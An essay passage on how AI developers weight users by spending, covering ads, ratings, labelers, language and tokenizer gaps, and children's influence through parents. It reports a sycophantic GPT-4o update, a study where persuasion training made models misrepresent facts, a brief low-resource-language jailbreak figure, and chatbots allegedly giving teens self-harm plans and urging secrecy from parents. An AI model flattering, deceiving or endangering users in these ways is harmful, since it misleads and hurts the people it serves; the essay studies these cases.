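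Companies still compete hard for these users. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to an OpenAI executive cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He called turning them into paying subscribers a challenge and said he expected announcements about UPI, the country's instant-payment system. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* lists user data, models better adapted to regional languages, and long-term revenue among the things companies hope to gain from free plans.

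This looks more like investment than generosity. A company that thinks ahead will count what a person may spend over many years as well as what she spends today. A student in Hyderabad who hopes to become an engineer therefore has some weight before she has paid anything. A sixty-year-old farm laborer who is unlikely ever to subscribe has almost none, even if both use the same free plan every day. India benefits because it has so many people like the student. A poor country with little prospect of growth can't expect the same treatment.

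### What an advertiser pays for

Advertising lets a company earn money from the laborer too. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August the ads ran in more than 40 countries and brought in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company credits them with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. It was also about to let businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy ads directly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to earn roughly $110 billion from free users by 2030, probably much of it from advertising.

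Spread over a billion users, the revenue in August came to about $1 per person per year, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $240. The business was only six months old and not every user sees ads, so the figure for free users may rise a great deal. It will not rise equally for everyone, because an advertiser is really paying for access to the user's purchasing power. The most that it makes sense to pay for showing an ad once is:

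value of one view = chance of a sale × profit on the sale

Suppose a phone maker earns $50 on each phone. If one in 1,000 people who see its ad buys a phone, each view is worth 5 cents to the company. Among people who live on $1.95 a day, perhaps one in 100,000 would buy, and a view is worth a twentieth of a cent. A seed merchant might offer more to reach a farmer in that group, but she can't spend much on seed either. OpenAI says that in most campaigns advertisers now pay per click or aim their bids at results such as purchases. This ties the price of an ad more closely to what the person seeing it can afford.

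Older advertising businesses show the same pattern. Pinterest, a social network, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and $0.21 elsewhere, according to The Decoder. Osawa and Oster's *In India, Many Internet Users, but Little Ad Revenue* describes the pattern at Google, Facebook and ByteDance. India had half a billion people online at the time, but most had too little to spend to interest advertisers.

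An ad-funded user therefore has a weight above zero, but it depends on her purchasing power just as a subscriber's does. She may also want a quick answer, while advertisers want her to stay longer and buy something. OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and doesn't let them influence what those answers say. If it keeps to this, advertisers can't buy a favorable recommendation, and the earlier problem of the farmer and the pesticide commissions doesn't arise. Advertisers' money could still affect which countries the company expands into, or how hard it works to keep people using the product.

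### Influence through use

Free users, including those with no money to spend, also have influence that doesn't depend on anyone paying for their attention. They can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company can also measure retention, meaning how many people come back after a week or a month. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares how they respond.

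This influence can be strong, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them, endorsed doubtful plans and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some of its testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, so the company released it.

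The episode is good evidence that ordinary users can change a model's behavior by rating its answers. It is weaker evidence about poor users, since OpenAI didn't break the ratings down by country or plan. Ratings can also be misleading, as when people liked individual flattering answers and then objected to a model that flattered everyone. Baum described this kind of measurement problem with the example of the environmentalist who drives fast.

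The earlier example of 100 people can show how much might change if a developer followed ratings instead of money. Suppose the developer adds a free plan and the ten poor adults start using it. Each heavy spender rates 20 answers a month, while each light spender and each poor adult rates five.

| Who | Number | Ratings each | Group's share of spending | Group's share of ratings | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
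| Heavy spenders | 10 | 20 | 83.3% | 44.4% | A |
| Light spenders | 40 | 5 | 16.7% | 44.4% | B |
| Poor adults | 10 | 5 | 0 | 11.1% | B |
| Children | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| People not yet born | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

People who prefer B now supply 55.6% of the ratings, so the developer builds B. A poor adult counts a quarter as much as a heavy spender, which is unequal but far better than not counting at all. If the developer weights ratings and spending equally, A wins again with 63.9%.

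Companies care about both retention and revenue, so users' ability to pay can still matter through the choice of what to measure. A test that counts how many people come back the next week gives a banker and a street vendor equal weight, while one that counts upgrades to a paid plan leaves out everyone who can't afford to upgrade. Even a company that measures retention has a reason to worry more about losing some users than others, because retention matters to it mainly when people who stay may eventually pay or see ads.

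Users can also rate only what the company shows them, so they can't rate a design that doesn't exist yet. People whose basic phones can't open the current version send no ratings, and the company may even mistake that for a lack of interest.

The people who use AI in a poor country do not represent everyone who lives there. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) found that users aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of the country's messages on consumer plans, based on users' stated ages. Slightly under 60% of Indian users have typically masculine names, although that gap is narrowing. If the people who use AI are also the ones who rate it, a young man who writes software in Bangalore has an influence on AI that his grandmother lacks.

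### Workers who label answers for a living

Some people in poor countries appear to influence AI more directly than any user does, because companies pay them to judge a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes this work at OpenAI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. Of the 19 who replied to a demographic survey, more than four in ten were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

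Labelers have less influence on a model than their share of the labels suggests, because the labels don't simply record what they like. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a labeler's weight is her share of the labels, which would seem to have given a few workers in Manila and Dhaka a larger say in the model than whole countries of users. But OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and selected applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgments. If the instructions favor the shorter of two correct answers, a worker who prefers long explanations will still choose the short one if she wants to keep her job, and her label will reflect the preference of whoever wrote the rule.

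The labelers' own judgment does have some influence on the model. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the instructions left plenty undecided. But they didn't choose what the questions were about, and most questions came from customers already using OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this tied the model to what those customers found valuable, and that the customers didn't represent everyone the technology would affect.

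Other annotation jobs leave even less room for opinion. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI filter. Their work made ChatGPT less likely to produce such material, which benefited people everywhere, but they were sorting text into categories that somebody else had chosen.

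These workers earn money from AI, and some may spend a little of it on AI. They are far too few to represent the billions of people around them, and nobody hired them to do so. An annotator in Nairobi may know why a chatbot's farming advice would fail in her home village, but she has nowhere to record that unless her task covers it.

### Who has neither money nor use

The 530 million adults who have a smartphone but no account stand to gain most from free plans. A company can learn from their questions, their ratings and whether they come back the next day, so they can influence AI even if they never pay for it.

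The 2 billion people who are offline add nothing to revenue, advertising or ratings unless someone else, such as a health worker or a grandchild, uses AI for them. Even then, the company sees only the other person's reactions. Young children are in a similar position when a parent holds the account. People who are not yet born can't use AI at all.

Much of poor people's absence from usage data can be corrected, and this may be easier than closing the gap in spending. A person with a cheap phone, a little data and a free plan can start rating AI responses long before she can afford $20 a month. She would still have less influence than someone who uses AI all day at work, and the company would still have more reason to please paying customers.

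An internet connection does not, however, help people when they are bystanders to someone else's use of AI. In the case of the misleading loan offer, the lender can rate the model's answer, but the borrower sees only the offer. She would have no way to rate the answer even if she had a phone, a bank account and a subscription of her own.

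## What do products lack when they are built for people who pay?

A student in Lagos who asks about photosynthesis in Yoruba may not get the same correct answer as a paying customer in London. Language is a good place to start looking for what products lack, because researchers can ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers.

### The same question in Yoruba

The best models have almost closed the gap between languages on tests of knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on a multiple-choice exam in many languages as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, reaches 98.5% in Yoruba and 99.6% in French. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 97.7% in French but only 87.0% in Yoruba. In the October 2025 edition, the best Yoruba score was 78.9% and the worst was 46.1%. The two editions use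 different versions of the exam, but that probably doesn't account for such a large improvement. Small models are usually cheaper, so people on tight budgets are more likely to encounter the remaining gap.

Writing a good answer is harder than picking the right option. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested written answers in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. An AI model invented situations set in the countries where people speak these languages, then wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the situations, requests and translations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how safely they handled the request and how well they used the language.

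| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The top two are commercial models, and the other three are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. GPT-5.6 Luna loses very little safety outside English, though the judge comes from the same company and may favor its style. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model, loses more than half its safety score and nearly all its fluency. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because the answer was too garbled to use, so counting only how often such a model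 helped would make it look safe.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller test of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did both the translating and the judging, so the exact rate is doubtful. In 2023, an attack using little-spoken languages worked on GPT-4 79% of the time, and safety training has evidently improved since then.

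Developers may not know how large these gaps are in their own products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most languages are largely absent from existing evaluations. The brief says tests of whether models help with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. That leaves English speakers exposed too, since an attacker can write in any language.

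### Paying more for the same sentence

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. Companies that charge by usage bill for each token. Churchill and Skiena (2026) explain in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* how tokenizers are usually built. Developers start with single characters and a large sample of text, find the pair of neighbors that occurs most often, and merge it into a new token. In "she shakes shoes," the first merge joins *s* and *h*. They repeat this until the vocabulary is full, at about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If most of the sample is English, common English words end up as single tokens, while Amharic words stay in fragments and even a single letter can take several tokens.

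Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about programming errors from English into five languages and counted the tokens under GPT-4o's tokenizer. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many as English, and Yoruba 2.37 times. Suppose a tutoring service sends the model 100,000 questions a month, each of which takes 100 tokens in English. At $2.50 per million tokens, the price Roy and colleagues use, the monthly bill for the questions is:

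English: 100,000 × 100 = 10 million tokens, or $25.00

Yoruba: 100,000 × 237 = 23.7 million tokens, or $59.25

The service also pays for the model's answers. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. GPT-4o's limit is 128,000 tokens, and Yoruba text that fills it would take only about 54,000 tokens in English, so a long lesson in Yoruba reaches the limit much sooner than the same lesson in English.

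The Yoruba figure is rough because Roy and colleagues relied on machine translation and checked it only for obvious errors. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) used published translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the same tokenizer needed 3.1 times as many tokens for Yoruba as for English and 6.8 times as many for Amharic. Results can vary a lot with the text. For Vietnamese, Câmara's ratio is 3.6, while Churchill and Skiena's is 1.5.

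When someone uses a free plan, the company pays for the computing. A question in Yoruba takes more than twice as many tokens to process as the same question in English, and it often comes from someone whose attention advertisers will pay little for. The tokenizer therefore gives the company another reason to prefer richer users.

Some languages spoken in rich countries also cost more to use than English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that French takes 31% to 58% more tokens than English across seven current tokenizers. With OpenAI's tokenizer, Basque costs about 1.6 times as much as English, the same as Wolof, the main language of Senegal. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, Hindi costs less than French.

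An experiment by Serval, who has built a tokenizer for French, shows how much the number of tokens a language needs depends on the developer's choices. He trained small tokenizers on mixtures of English and French, changing only the proportions. With no French in the mixture, French needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and made English 3.8% longer. A language's share of the mixture works much like a welfare weight, since languages compete for limited room in the vocabulary. Moving from zero to a small weight brought most of the benefit here.

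### Too little money or too little text?

Models learn from text, and most African languages have little of it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a huge collection of non-English web pages that developers use for training. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents, compared with less than 0.5% for all African languages together. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested models on the features of many languages. The amount of digital material in a language was the best predictor of accuracy, followed by the language's similarity to English.

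Expertise is also scarce. AfriGuard needed at least three native speakers for each language to label and check its data. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that papers covering more languages are not cited more often, so academics have little career incentive to take on the extra work. Some languages also pose technical problems. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but its tone accents and the dots under some letters can cause words to be split into many tokens.

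Each of these explanations depends partly on money. Most web text comes from people who have devices, internet access and time. Universities that train language researchers also cost money. A shortage of text may therefore result from a community's past poverty, even if no AI company ever looked at what its members spend.

Comparing the number of people who speak a language with the size of their economy can help separate the explanations. Blasi and colleagues found that a language's share of GDP predicted the number of research papers about it better than its number of users did, although the two measures overlap heavily. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests whether models know about notable events around the world, found a similar pattern. When researchers asked in each region's own language, accuracy correlated strongly with GDP (0.77) but only weakly with population. The pattern is less clear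 in Europe. For each language, *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) multiplies the GDP of every country where the language is official by the share of people there who speak it, then adds the results. All seven open-weight models tended to do better in languages with larger totals, but the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 and only the two highest were statistically significant.

Languages in which speakers, money and text don't go together are more informative. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) counted the language models available online for each language. Doubling the number of speakers was associated with only about 24% more models. Breton, which has some 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Cultural loyalty and public research money are more likely explanations than wealth,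 because nearly all Breton speakers also speak French, so a company would gain hardly any customers by adding Breton. The number of models doesn't follow wealth for Wu Chinese either. Its 80 million speakers live in and around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China, yet it has only ten models, the same number as Nigerian Pidgin. People who speak Wu mostly write in standard Chinese.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o offers another comparison. By Câmara's count, the number of tokens Hindi needs relative to English fell from 5.4 to 1.5, while for Amharic it fell only from 10.0 to 6.8. This is what one would expect if OpenAI cared more about India than Ethiopia. But Churchill and Skiena report that Armenian fell from 10.0 to 1.8. Armenia has about 3 million people and a much smaller economy than Ethiopia's. Its language does have far more text online, including a Wikipedia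 roughly twenty times the size of the Amharic one. (Armenians abroad add some purchasing power, though probably not enough to explain the difference.)

The shortage of text therefore looks like the more direct cause of the language gap. Money probably matters mainly because it affects how much text gets produced over many years. If Amharic speakers became richer tomorrow, the models wouldn't improve until someone wrote, collected or paid for more Amharic text. The evidence is only a set of correlations and a few telling cases. A proper test would change what people can spend without changing the available text, and nobody seems to have done that for AI.

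### Training a model to win customers

There is experimental evidence on the related question of what happens to a model's honesty when its developer rewards it for winning people over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign messages from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from real news articles.

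For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 different people, who each gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version. The other method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict what the simulated people had thought. The researchers then tested the trained models on new items against the originals, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful statements. These are the results for text feedback, where 50% would mean that training made the model no more persuasive:

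| Task and harm measured | Model | Contests won after training | Harmful outputs before | Harmful outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
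| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also rose in both models. The models had been instructed to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded them for lying. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. The audience couldn't check the claim and may simply have found it appealing.

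The gains with simulated shoppers carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The increases are sometimes small in absolute terms. In sales, Qwen produced about one more misleading pitch in every 280, with almost no gain. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model can become more popular without becoming less truthful. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a developer with better safeguards might get different results.

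El and Zou argue that the public usually bears such harms unless a court holds the company liable. The people harmed differ between the tasks. The buyer of the watch case is a paying customer, but her influence over the product didn't protect her from being misled. She can at least ask for a refund or leave a bad review. One of the news posts was about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The families of the dead were not part of the audience whose approval shaped the post.

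The experiment shows that a model trained to please its audience can become less honest without anyone asking for that. Because every simulated person's choice counted equally, the experiment can't show how much worse people fare when they have less to spend.

### Medicines for small markets

Economists have measured the effect of money more directly in medicine, where few new drugs are for neglected diseases. *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases* (Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues, 2002) counted 1,393 drugs with a new active ingredient brought to market between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases and tuberculosis. *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases* (Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues, 2013) counted four out of 336 for neglected diseases between 2000 and 2011. Both shares are about 1%, although neglected diseases caused about 11% of the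 world's ill health in the later period.

Counts like these can't show that money is the reason, because tropical diseases might also be harder to treat. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for drugs that young people take shrank. Scientific progress didn't cause these shifts, so any response by drug companies was probably to the market.

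"Market Size in Innovation" (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) estimated that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4%. The effect largely held after the analysis accounted for differences in scientific opportunity.

A later paper, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), used newer data from more countries and found a much weaker response. It estimated that a 1% larger market brings only 0.23% more new drugs. If that held at every scale, a market one-hundredth the size of another would still attract about a third as many new drugs, but neglected diseases get far fewer.

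One plausible reason is that a drug company must pay for research and clinical trials before it can sell a drug. A somewhat smaller market means somewhat fewer drugs, but below a certain size no company can expect to recover its costs, so none develops a drug. Neither study measured what happens below that size, since both used markets where people could pay. Still, their results make it hard to argue that scientific difficulty alone explains the neglect. Purchase commitments, in which donors promise to buy a drug if someone develops it, are meant to give companies a reason to expect they will recover their costs.

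### Facebook's misinformation budget

Social media is closer to AI, since one company serves billions of people with much the same software, and most of them pay nothing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of the company's internal documents. Frenkel and Alba (2021), in the *New York Times* article *In India, Facebook Grapples With an Amplified Version of Its Problems*, reported that, according to one document, Facebook had set aside 87% of its global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation for the United States and 13% for everywhere else. North Americans made up only about 10% of its daily users.

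A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out the outside fact-checkers who work with the company, most of whom were based in other countries. His objection is fair, since the split doesn't cover everything Facebook spent on fighting misinformation, but it doesn't apply to the split within the budget the document covered.

Revenue seems to explain only part of how Facebook divided this budget. On these figures, the company budgeted roughly sixty times as much per daily user in the United States as elsewhere. The United States and Canada brought in a little under half of its revenue in 2020, or about seven times as much per user as the rest of the world. If the budget had followed revenue alone, other countries would have received about half of it, not 13%. American politicians and journalists could cause Facebook trouble in ways that a village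 council in Assam couldn't, and the company's tools for detecting falsehoods probably worked best in English. People with little money often lack political influence over a foreign company too, so they can fare even worse than their spending would predict.

### How AI differs from a drug

Much of what a general AI model learns for one group of customers carries over to others, whereas a cholesterol drug does nothing for malaria, however much its maker invests in it. Anthropic's latest Yoruba scores are an example, since a model that knows more biology can use that knowledge in any language it understands. Medicine has a few similar cases, such as ivermectin, which Merck developed for livestock and which later proved to be an excellent treatment for river blindness, a disease of the rural poor.

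Adapting an existing model is also far cheaper than developing a drug. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, an organization in Uganda, turned Qwen 3, an open-weight Chinese model, into a pair of models that understand most of Uganda's languages better than any earlier model did. The AfriGuard researchers used their data to train a filter that spots harmful requests in African languages, and it performed about as well as models up to thirty times its size. Lacuna Fund and Google.org supported that work, so it didn't depend on what speakers of these languages could spend.

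Sometimes one group's purchasing power helps a poorer group by accident. Câmara found that a tokenizer built for Brazilian Portuguese uses about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua text than the best of six global tokenizers. He runs a company that develops language models in Brazil, so he has an interest in the result, but the tokenizer he tested isn't his own. The tokenizer fails badly on languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

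Cheap adaptation has limits. An adapted model normally keeps its original tokenizer, and changing the tokenizer means retraining part of the model. Serving people also keeps costing money after the model is finished. Facebook's problem in India required more than a one-time translation, because rumors change every week and someone who knows the language and the politics has to keep up with them.

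Adaptation also mainly helps the people who use the adapted model. Sunbird can give a farmer in Uganda a model that answers her well in her own language, but it can't protect her from a lender who uses a different model to write misleading offers.

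## Can parents' spending speak for children?

A ten-year-old in a rich family may have her own tablet and a chatbot that helps with her homework. Under the payment rule, she still has no more weight of her own than the poorest adult, because any money a company earns from her use comes from someone else. But parents spend a great deal on their children, so she may have influence through them.

### Many children use AI, but few can buy it

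Children face legal barriers as well as a lack of income. In the United States and Britain, a child can usually back out of a contract unless it was for necessities such as food, so sellers prefer to deal with an adult. A child who wants a bank card typically needs a parent to open the account.

Age limits add another barrier. The most popular chatbots officially have a minimum age of 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a separate version of ChatGPT that the company automatically gives to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Anthropic set the minimum age for its Claude app at 18. But in 2025, Google began opening its Gemini app to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts.

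An American privacy law helps explain why 13 is the usual age limit. It requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a younger child. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, this duty applies when a company actually knows that such children use its service. A company can avoid the expense by banning them, and it then has little reason to look for children who ignore the ban.

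Many do ignore it. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that advises families and campaigns for safer technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, and about a quarter used AI at least weekly. The share who had ever used a chatbot or companion rose from 36% at age nine to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13.

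Older teenagers use AI widely in other countries too. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. The sample includes young adults and, because Gallup surveyed people online, leaves out young people without internet access.

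Children have some influence when they use an AI, unlike the twenty children in the earlier example, who sent no ratings. But a ten-year-old who enters a false birth date may look like an adult in the company's data, so the company can learn from her reactions without learning what ten-year-olds need.

Frequent use doesn't show that children like a product, either. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12, and 11% of teenage users, told Common Sense Media that they enjoy AI "a lot." The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other type of screen media in the survey. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a word processor, or may have mixed feelings about it. A company couldn't tell which of these was true by measuring only how often children came back.

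### The case for parents as proxies

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of how a family's money can serve a child who has none. In his model, an altruistic parent counts the child's well-being as part of her own. As a simple version, suppose a mother divides her budget between c_p for herself and c_k for her child so as to maximize:

log c_p + b log c_k

The number b measures how much the mother cares about the child's well-being compared with her own. She divides the budget so that one more dollar would add the same amount to the total whether she or the child received it, which means 1/c_p = b/c_k. The child then gets b/(1 + b) of the budget, which is half if she cares equally about both of them and a third if she cares half as much about the child as about herself.

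The payment-weighted formula can include this kind of care. If a family spends s on AI, everyone together spends S, and the parent gives the child's preferences a share a of the decision, the child's weight is:

w_child = a × s / S

In the earlier example of 100 people, ten heavy spenders want design A and all twenty children want design B. Suppose each heavy spender has one child, and the other ten children belong to the poor adults. If the heavy spenders give their children a 30% share, each $20 subscription counts as $14 for A and $6 for B. With the $40 from the light spenders, B has $100 and loses to A's $140. If the share rises to 50%, B wins by $140 to $100. Caring parents can therefore change what a developer builds, even if the developer never thinks about children.

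Becker's model treats the family as if one person made its decisions. Later economists, including Pierre-André Chiappori, developed "collective" models in which each adult has separate preferences and a weight in the family's decisions that can depend on who controls the money. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. So what a child gets can depend on which parent has the money, as well as on how much the family has. In the simplest collective models the child has no weight, and her interests count only because the adults care about her.

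Most parents seem to care a lot about their children. James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger asked Americans what they would pay to reduce the risk of a fatal disease. Economists express such answers as a value per statistical life. If a parent would pay $120 to reduce a child's risk of death by one in 100,000, the value is $120 × 100,000, or $12 million. Hammitt and Haninger's estimates were $12–15 million for children and $6–10 million for adults. Mark Dickie and Victoria Messman found that parents would pay about twice as much to spare a child a short illness as to spare themselves one.

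Those were answers to survey questions, and people don't always spend as they say they would. When Robin Jenkins, Nicole Owens and Lanelle Wiggins used bicycle helmet purchases to estimate the value of protection, they got lower figures for children than for adults. However, a helmet's price shows only the minimum a buyer would pay for that protection. Even so, on this evidence a parent looks like a far better proxy than a stranger.

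### What parents can't see

The people in the disease survey knew the risk and how much their money would reduce it, but a parent choosing a chatbot knows neither. She can try it for an evening, but she won't learn how it would answer her unhappy 14-year-old after months of conversation.

In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behavior, then gave them detailed, personalized plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). A parent who glanced at the start of such an answer might have found it reassuring.

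In a complaint filed in June 2026, Florida argues that OpenAI left parents largely uninformed about their children's use of its chatbot. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, but parents and children didn't have to link their accounts. Parents who did link them received alerts only in "limited situations" and couldn't ask to see what their child had told the chatbot. OpenAI has since added controls for parents in ChatGPT for Teens.

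A chatbot can also make it harder for parents to learn that something is wrong. Arizona's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The Florida complaint recounts the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. He told it that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. His parents didn't know about the danger, so they had little reason to pay for a safer product.

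Better information would help even if the payment rule stayed the same. Common Sense Media tests products for families, and in October 2026 it reported that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe version. If enough parents act on such reports, companies that protect children better should earn more from them. But a tester can examine only a small sample of possible conversations, and the product may change a month later.

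### When parents and children disagree

Even a fully informed parent may want something the child doesn't. In Becker's simplest model, the mother cares about the child's well-being as the child experiences it. Real parents also have their own ideas about what is good for a child and may be right to put those ideas first.

A teenager with an essay due tomorrow, for example, may want ChatGPT to write it, while her father wants it to make her think. Ortutay reports that OpenAI built the teen version's study support to help students learn instead of handing them answers. The father may be the better judge of her long-term interests, but what he wants is a poor guide to what she wants. Under Baum's distinction between standing and measurement, the daughter has some standing through her father, but anyone who looks only at his purchases will mismeasure her preferences.

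Monitoring is a harder case. Florida treats parents' inability to see what a child tells ChatGPT as a fault in the product, and for many families it may be one. But a boy who wants to ask whether he is gay, or whether it's normal for his stepfather to hit him, has reason to want that privacy. If a company gives parents full transcripts because they pay, he may stop asking. A parent who is the source of the danger is a very poor proxy for the child, yet under the payment rule that parent's money counts the same as anyone else's.

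Researchers have learned more about children's own preferences by asking them. In workshops that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, held in Scottish schools, many children preferred physical art materials to making pictures with AI. Some didn't want to use AI once they had learned about its effects on the environment. Children of color were frustrated when image generators failed to produce people who looked like them. The parents whom the institute surveyed were worried mainly about inappropriate and inaccurate information. Both sets of concerns are reasonable, but a product built to satisfy the parents could leave the children's complaints unanswered. (The toy company Lego supported the research, so the finding about art materials suited its sponsor.)

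UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, consulted 245 adolescents in five countries for its guidance on AI. They raised concerns about privacy and about machines replacing human contact. UNICEF published the results in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so teenagers who have grown up with chatbots might answer differently.

Children's current use of chatbots suggests that they want both practical help and comfort. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* that most say they use them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. OpenAI's teen version restricts romantic and sexual conversations and stops the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings. Many parents will welcome these limits, but a lonely 15-year-old may feel that the company has taken away the part she liked best.

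It isn't clear who is right about companionship, and neither parents' spending nor children's clicks can settle it. Gallup found that young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness, but its researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. A strict limit could therefore protect some children and deprive others of a harmless comfort.

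### Children whom no customer represents

Under the payment rule, a child with no money of her own also gets no influence through a parent who has none, however much the parent cares. In the formula for the child's weight, s is zero, so the weight is zero for every value of a. Suppose three parents each give their child half the say. The heavy spender's child has $10 a month counted for her, the light spender's child has 50 cents, and the poor parent's child has nothing.

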